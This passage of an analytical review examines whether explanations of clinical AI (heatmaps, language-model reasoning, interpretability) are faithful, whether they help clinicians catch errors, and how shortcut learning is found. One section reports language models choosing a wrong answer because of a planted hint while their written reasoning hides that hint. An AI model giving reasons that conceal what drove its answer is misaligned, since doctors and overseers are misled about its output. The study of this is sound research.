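That fairly describes what a doctor would get from the LLaVA-RAD heatmap, or from a Guided Backpropagation map that hardly depends on what the network learned. But it is too sweeping for post hoc explanations in general. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test and, on breast scans, picked out regions that affected the output far more than random regions did. Counterfactual explanations are true of the model by construction.

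The faithfulness tests also don't address much of the defenders' case. Hatherley and colleagues claim that approximate explanations can help doctors predict a model's behaviour, work more accurately with it and justify their decisions. The first two are claims about people, which deleting pixels from an image can't test. A failed test shows that a particular heatmap doesn't give doctors reasons for an output, but it doesn't refute Amann and colleagues' view that doctors should have reasons whenever they are available.

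The critics also disagree about the remedy. Rudin recommends a readable model, while Ghassemi and colleagues would accept an opaque one that had passed rigorous tests. Evidence that heatmaps are unfaithful doesn't favor either position.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can give a diagnosis along with fluent written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. Unlike a heatmap, this reasoning may come before the answer. Because the model bases each word on the text so far, the reasoning could be part of how it reaches the diagnosis. It could also be a plausible justification for a diagnosis the model would have given anyway.

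*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that have since been replaced, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then blanked out one step of the written reasoning at a time and ran the model again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

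If removing a step from a model's explanation doesn't change its diagnosis, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model didn't use the step. When several steps point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them may change nothing even though the model relied on them together. The model could also work out the missing step again.

Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so it harmed slightly more predictions than it improved. Afolabi and colleagues report that it improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but they are comparing the rate of improvement among the few questions a model had got wrong (eight for ChatGPT) with the rate of harm among the many it had got right.

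Their test with hints is more persuasive. They added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A doctor who reads a medical argument for the wrong option would not know that the model had chosen it because of a hint. In practice, the hint might be a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the patient's notes.

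*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is true if the reasoning only leaves something out, which would make it sound but incomplete in Markus and colleagues' terms. Reasoning is harder to defend as faithful when it presents medical findings as the grounds for an answer the model would not have given without the hint.

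Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex, then checked whether the model's reasoning reflected the change. In one case they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic". The model, a small version of Llama, still produced reasoning about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

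Across the 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in an average of 72.9% of cases, with a range of 26% to 96% between models. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Leaving the change out of the reasoning may sometimes have been reasonable too, for example if the patient's age had no bearing on the question. The 72.9% therefore probably overstates how often the reasoning was unfaithful. The mountain sickness case is still hard to justify, because the model described a condition that was no longer in the question.

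Accuracy stayed about the same in two further tests, one in which the models continued from corrupted written reasoning and one in which they were asked to answer with no reasoning at all. The models apparently didn't need the reasoning to answer these questions. However, most of the models were small, and exam questions may be easy to answer from memory. A larger model working through a difficult case might depend on its reasoning much more.

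*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the study by Afolabi and colleagues as small and limited to multiple-choice questions, and says no equivalent exists for free-text notes that follow a patient over time. It also warns that a checklist of good clinical reasoning can't measure faithfulness, because a model may state all the right reasons without having used them. To measure it, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

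A model's stated reasons can be useful as an argument even if they are unfaithful. If the stated reason for recommending a drug is that the patient's kidneys are healthy, the doctor can check the blood test and the guideline, whether or not kidney function affected the recommendation. A heatmap doesn't give the doctor a claim like this to check. But the doctor can't assume from the stated reason that the recommendation would have been different if the kidneys had been failing.

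### Looking inside the model

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a model's internal activity directly, without relying on heatmaps or on what the model writes. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activity in one layer of the model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something people can recognise, and they can test this by altering the feature or the layers around it.

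Sadanandan and Behzadan describe related work on MedGemma, which sometimes changed its answer about an X-ray when the same question was worded differently. Researchers examined the inside of the model and traced this behaviour to a feature in layer 17 of 34. They then retrained only layers 15 to 19, which made the answers more consistent.

The model's heatmaps remained unfaithful after the repair, since attention in the retrained version was still almost unrelated to the patches that mattered. Retraining all the layers made the answers even more consistent, but a model can become more consistent by using the image less, and this version gave the same answer without the X-ray up to 78% of the time.

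Hatherley and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability promising, but this example is far from a tool that doctors could use with patients. The test set contained 98 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, and the model was small, with about 4 billion weights. The work also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give to hospitals. It produced a modified model for developers, not an explanation for doctors. Before a future system showed doctors a list of active features, such as "fluid around the lung", someone would have to test those labels too, for instance by switching a feature off and checking that the diagnosis changed.

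## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors

An explanation that exposes a fault protects a patient only if the clinician notices the fault and rejects the output. Amann and colleagues expect clinicians to do this, and American law makes a similar assumption when it exempts software whose advice a clinician can independently review. Researchers have tested this expectation by giving clinicians the same model outputs with and without explanations.

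If explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors, clinicians should follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Their average accuracy can't show whether both happen. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians who see only its answers follow 75% of the correct ones and reject half of the wrong ones, so they make 60 + 10 = 70 right decisions. With a persuasive explanation, they follow 90% of the correct answers but reject only 25% of the wrong ones, which gives 72 + 5 = 77 right decisions. With an explanation that reveals errors, they still follow 75% of the correct answers but reject 85% of the wrong ones, which gives 60 + 17 = 77.

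| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed, out of 80 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 77 | 77 |
| Right decisions if the model is wrong about 40 patients | 65 | 64 | 79 |

Both explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 77%, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. But clinicians miss 15 of the model's errors when they see the persuasive explanation, compared with three when they see the revealing one. If the hospital's patients change and the model becomes less accurate, the persuasive explanation is slightly worse than no explanation (last row).

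### Deliberately biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw only the model's predictions, and the others also saw heatmaps.

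Each clinician was meant to see three cases with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much each version changed their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
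|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, but that improvement could be due to chance. The margin of error ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

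Unfaithful heatmaps probably don't explain this result. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reflects age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour comments that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is meant to communicate and what the particular one shows. A doctor who assumes there is a good reason for the model to use bone won't see a problem with the heatmap.

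### Where the gain on chest X-rays came from

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw a score from the model, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without.

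The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since both groups identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. On the 43 clear X-rays, radiologists with heatmaps wrongly reported a lesion about 10 times on average, compared with about 14 times for those without heatmaps.

Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the model's correct outputs, compared with 72.4% without them, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. They agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, as if the heatmaps made it more persuasive. The model's published accuracy implies that it was right on 45 images and wrong on five, so each radiologist gained about four right answers from following it more often when it was right and lost about a third of an answer from overruling it less often when it was wrong. The drop in overruled errors rests on only five images and may be chance,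 but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch mistakes.

Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that heatmaps help experts overrule wrong outputs. That is the paper's general conclusion, and it holds for the other group of participants, 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards. With heatmaps, the workers overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% without them. Their heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one. A worker could check the marked place for a missing component, whereas a faint shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous even after someone has pointed to it.

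### Naming the evidence as well as locating it

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system designed to address Rudin's objection that heatmaps show only which parts of an image a model used. The system names features dermatologists already look for, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlines them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnoses, and finally with its explanations too.

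The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnoses, and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanations, but the second increase could be due to chance. Their trust in the system rose by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. They agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards, though this difference could also be due to chance.

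This result is awkward for advocates of interpretable models as well as for defenders of post hoc explanations. The system worked much like a concept-bottleneck model. It first looked for the named features, then diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. The clinicians could follow that final step exactly, but this didn't make them significantly more accurate.

A second study by the group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and fell for 20. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the new version helped more than the earlier one because its diagnoses were more accurate and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and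 confidence for each image. However, they always saw the explanations the second time they reviewed the same images, so part of the gain might have come from seeing the images again.

Other trials have compared one type of explanation with another. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations of the individual case worked better than general ones. One radiology trial shows why this is only partly good news. It gave 220 American physicians eight chest X-rays each, with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

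When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to tell which group did better. The boxes also led physicians to accept advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The trial had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether either kind was better than none. But neither kind protected physicians well from wrong advice, after which they made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

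### What the reviews add

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Two others found that explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, the result expected if explanations make AI safer. This count weights small and large studies equally, so it is better evidence that results vary than of how often explanations help.

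Much of the research is also weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The increase from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

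As in the first melanoma study, the prediction helped the neurosurgeons a good deal and the explanation added little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review, suggests that this benefit from predictions is common. Of 87 comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI, 76 had positive results. Explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

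Some studies that found a benefit from explanations can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a benefit, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that made clinicians accept all advice would therefore have scored very well.

### Advice from language models

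A language model can produce a written explanation of its diagnosis, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a coloured overlay. However, access to a good model does not guarantee better diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with a chatbot diagnosed written cases no better than doctors without one, even though the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. Models have improved greatly since the trial took place in late 2023, so doctors now lose more accuracy when they ignore a model's good advice.

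The format of a language model's advice seems to affect how well doctors catch its errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists received advice in different formats. They were most accurate when the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, and they were also better at judging when to rely on its advice. They were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the model gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors normally use.

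One plausible reason is that written steps contain claims a radiologist can check against the scan, such as "the edge of the mass is smooth", even if the steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A list contains no such claims, and its familiar format may make a wrong entry look credible.

### Why the results differ

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. This fits much of the evidence. The factory worker only had to glance at the right part of the board, and a nurse shown an attribution that points to the oxygen reading can check the sensor in a few seconds. A highlighted patch of lung helps less, because the radiologist still has to decide what the shadow is.

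Most experiments also leave out the patient. A doctor reading a case on a screen can't listen to the lungs, repeat a blood test or ask when the cough started, and these may be the best ways to follow up a suspicious explanation. Explanations could be more useful on a ward for that reason, but ward staff are also interrupted and aren't looking for planted errors, which could make explanations less useful. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, so nobody knows yet which effect is larger.

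Time pressure makes people rely on AI advice. In one study in the same review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, while those with AI advice relied on it and performed as well as colleagues without a limit. This helps only if the advice is good. More time doesn't guarantee more checking, either. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment could have spent about 42 seconds on each X-ray but typically took about 10, with or without a heatmap.

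According to Jackson and colleagues, experts tend to trust AI less than other clinicians do and are better at resisting its mistakes. As a result, they also sometimes reject advice that would have corrected them. Non-experts have more to gain from good advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, report that doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited, but the title limits this finding to correct advice.

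Clinicians may also need expertise to benefit from an explanation. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with the most experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained the most from explanations, while those who rarely used the technique became less accurate. A clinician who can't recognise a suspicious pattern of dots can't check whether the system has correctly identified one. Chanda and colleagues found no such relationship in their later study, but they measured experience by years in dermatology, not by how often people used dermoscopy.

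### Automation bias and its remedies

Several of these experiments show automation bias, and explanations don't reliably correct it. Even Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Mor Vered and colleagues in which explanations sometimes made it worse. They also cite Malin Eiband and colleagues' finding that explanations that give no real insight into a recommendation can produce about as much reported trust as genuine ones.

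Clinicians also often reject good advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research on second-opinion systems in which this error was more frequent than accepting bad advice. Jackson and colleagues describe hospital trials in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes.

Making clinicians less likely to follow the model's wrong answers can also make them more likely to reject its correct ones. Suppose a hospital tells the clinicians in the opening example to be more sceptical. They now reject 70% of the model's wrong answers instead of 50%, but they follow only 60% of its correct ones instead of 75%. The warning has reduced automation bias, but the clinicians make 48 + 14 = 62 right decisions, eight fewer than before, so patients are worse off overall.

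Hatherley and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing, or designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. For example, the software could make clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before it displays an output. Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that such designs can reduce overreliance but make a system less pleasant to use. This could be a serious drawback on a ward, where staff may find ways around a screen that slows them down.

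There is little medical evidence for asking clinicians for their judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation first. People who have already made a judgement may be reluctant to change it, so they may reject good advice as well as bad. Asking first is easier to justify when the model is often wrong or the clinician is usually right. It also gives the hospital a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output, which it needs to tell whether the clinician agreed with the model or deferred to it.

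Other remedies change how the software presents its advice. One study found that clinicians were more likely to agree with an instruction than with a neutral description of what the model had detected. Descriptions might therefore make clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice, though presumably also less likely to follow correct advice. Software can also display the model's certainty, but this can't help clinicians catch errors that have a high certainty score. Another study found that displaying certainty improved diagnosis overall, but that clinicians did worse when the model appeared highly certain.

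Training clinicians about AI has been disappointing so far. In a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues, cited by Bjelogrlic and colleagues, doctors who used a language model still showed automation bias after training in AI. Giving clinicians feedback on when they were right to follow or overrule the model seems more promising, because it would teach them about the specific system they use. None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had tried such feedback, and only one had tracked how clinicians' use of AI changed over time.

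Catching a model's errors depends on clinicians' independent judgement, which may decline as they use AI. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite evidence that doctors who perform endoscopies became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after they had routinely used AI.

### What clinicians ask for

In 2019 Tonekaboni and colleagues published interviews with ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own reasoning, especially when they disagreed with the model. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and where the model tended to fail. They saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

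The developers of Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital that warns of sepsis, tried to earn trust without explaining its predictions. They involved frontline staff in defining the problem, kept asking for feedback and left decisions to the clinicians. A specialist nurse monitored the predictions, checked the patient's chart and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor could question the nurse, who had examined the record independently of the model. The project shows that staff can work with an unexplained model, but not that they catch more of its errors than they would with explanations.

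Clinicians often say that explanations make them more willing to use AI. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British radiologists assessed how far lung cancers had spread, using simulated AI advice. Three quite different kinds of explanation all made them more willing to adopt the system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found higher trust with explanations in four of seven imaging studies.

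But willingness and trust are poor guides to whether an explanation improves decisions. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised both trust and confidence without significantly improving accuracy. In the trial with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes did much better when the advice was correct than those who saw typical X-rays, but the two groups' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly. A hospital that relied on such ratings to choose between the two displays might therefore have picked the worse one.

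Clinicians and patients also put a lot of faith in human oversight. Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a mixed panel that included health professionals, patients and students. The panel gave top priority to human review of automated decisions, and 84% of participants considered it critical. A short briefing on how explanation methods work, including their limits, did not substantially change how much transparency participants wanted. But automation bias undermines human review. Even where a clinician reviews each output with an explanation on the screen, a hospital has to measure how often reviewers reject wrong outputs, and how often they reject correct ones, to know how well the review works.

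## Whether testing finds the faults that inspection would find

Clinicians often follow a model's wrong outputs even when the screen shows an explanation, so a hospital needs to find the model's faults before anyone relies on it. London trusts rigorous tests to find them. His opponents reply that people also need to look at how the model works, because it can pass a test for the wrong reasons, as the models that rated asthma as protective could have done. Researchers recorded how they discovered past failures, and these records offer some evidence on whether testing is enough.

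Many of these failures involve shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical bearing on it, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A shortcut may stop working after a dataset shift, when the model is used with patients or equipment that differ from those in the training data. Researchers check for this with external validation, which tests the model on patients from places or times that the training data did not cover.

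Performance can drop even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on the dataset its developers had used. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second dataset, which came from the same institution but extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

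### A pneumonia network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network of the same design as CheXNet on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because that set included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

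About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH X-rays. If you pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first probably came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A program that ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients without using the images had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within a single institution, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

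They then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two institutions.

| Share of patients with pneumonia (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on an ordinary test and the worse it did in Indiana.

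Another network correctly identified which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because in a typical NIH image about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty.

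The same thing could happen inside one hospital. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error. Zech and colleagues learned how it did this only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

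External testing exposed this fault, and inspection then helped to explain it. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the case as a reason to use interpretability tools and say that the network relied on hospital artefacts "rather than actual pathology". This overstates the fault, since the network still did far better than guessing in Indiana. The case supports testing in other hospitals at least as strongly as it supports using interpretability tools.

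### COVID-19 networks and the markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a network could have used any difference between the sources to classify the images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and negative images from the NIH.

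The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, in which the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on new images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem.

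Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that journals had added, and the edges of the image. To find other differences between positive and negative X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive. The network made the lungs cloudier, which is a sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

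They checked these clues by experiment. Swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the direction they expected, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it measures the effect on the output directly.

Testing and inspection both exposed the fault here, but DeGrave and colleagues also found shortcuts that an outside test could miss, because they could raise a network's score even in a new hospital. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help them predict COVID-19 wherever its rate differed between men and women.

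DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support looking inside a model before using it, though the experiments were the most convincing part of that work. Developers can also check their data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness, separates the positive images from the negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

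### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

The Epic Sepsis Model is a separate product from the Epic deterioration model that hospitals used during the pandemic. Its first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept its details secret. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

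Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined the outcome. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model's 50 inputs included medication orders. The model could therefore raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

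A study of 77,000 patients measured how much the accuracy of an AI sepsis tool depended on when it made its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the equivalent of an AUC of 0.87 using predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 using data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, using predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

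Testing exposed this fault, but an ordinary external test might not have. Doctors everywhere order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model could have had an AUC near 0.87 at any hospital that counted all its predictions. To find the fault, the testers had to know which predictions came too late to be useful. Anyone who had read the list of inputs and the definition of sepsis onset could have raised this concern before a hospital started using the model.

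The Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth reports, however, that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff had access to Epic's alerts. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes the five-month comparison, which assigned about 600 patients to usual care or to care with the alerts. The alerts also went to pharmacists, who could speed up treatment. A late warning can still help if a doctor suspects sepsis but the antibiotics have not arrived. Neither the AUC nor an inspection of the model would have revealed this benefit, so London's demand for trials in real care makes sense.

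### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records, whereas the first version used the same weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The second version's AUC fell only slightly when the study counted only scores from before clinicians had acted.

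The new version is harder to read than the one it replaced, but it performed better at every site. This doesn't refute Rudin, because hospitals could not read the old version either, but the old version's simple design was not enough to protect patients. Hospitals still have to test the new version locally, because the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one hospital system and 37 at another.

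Ordinary external testing is unlikely to reveal a shortcut described in recent work on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It may then do well in every hospital but miss untreated patients, who need it most. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, a gap that researchers found by testing the two groups separately.

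In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for the same fault in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and reports. They attached small classifiers to 17 points in its image network to see where its confidence rose. The pattern was consistent with a drain shortcut, but the AUCs were close, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The labels were also unreliable. Of the five images they inspected, three were listed as having no drain but contained one.

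Another approach is to edit an X-ray and see how a network's output changes. *RoentMod* (2025) presents software for this and reports signs that leading networks trained to detect many diseases at once may use shortcuts. One suspected cause is that diseases often occur together, so a network can treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Inspection can also miss faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to use shortcuts and then checked whether explanations revealed them. In one case they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could judge bone age from the tag. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

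A network counted as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the linked category. Saliency maps could reveal a visible tag if the user knew what to look for and chose images that contained it, but they worked less well for the blur. On images without the shortcut, maps from faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell the networks apart conclusively. Some maps also gave false alarms for networks that didn't rely on a shortcut.

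Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants could not reliably detect the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation. With a warning, they benefited only from the kind that measures how much the output depends on a feature the user names, and only when the shortcut was visible. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but shortcuts in hospital data can be much subtler than a tag.

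*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues already knew from the poor results in Spain that something was wrong, and the markers were plainly visible, so their success does not contradict Adebayo and colleagues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use image features that people cannot see, and it proposes a way to locate them. A doctor who looked at the highlighted area might still not know what the network had found there.

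### How much testing happens

London's argument depends on tests that few devices have had. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications about the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and 12 had posted results. Just three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, complications or readmissions.

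The search may have missed some trials, such as those registered only outside the United States. But even if it found just one in ten of the devices evaluated on such outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2%. Most of the studies were observational, and many had small, homogeneous groups of patients or left out vulnerable people. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a system that often clears a device because it resembles one already on sale.

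Some devices don't need a trial that measures deaths. If software measures the size of the heart on a scan, comparing its results with expert measurements may be enough. The European cancer panel accepted a similar comparison for counting stained cells. Many of the 1,357 devices may be like this. The need for a trial is greater when a model changes who gets treatment.

These figures show that London's standard for using an opaque model, applied strictly, would justify very few of the devices now on sale for high-stakes decisions. They don't show that the standard is wrong, but a hospital can't cite his argument in favour of a product that has passed only a test on stored data. The figures don't show that Rudin and Amann are right either, because a readable model or a heatmap doesn't prove that patients do better. But inspection is more useful while testing is this limited, since more faults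 remain for it to find.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers usually use both testing and inspection to support a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions to challenge.

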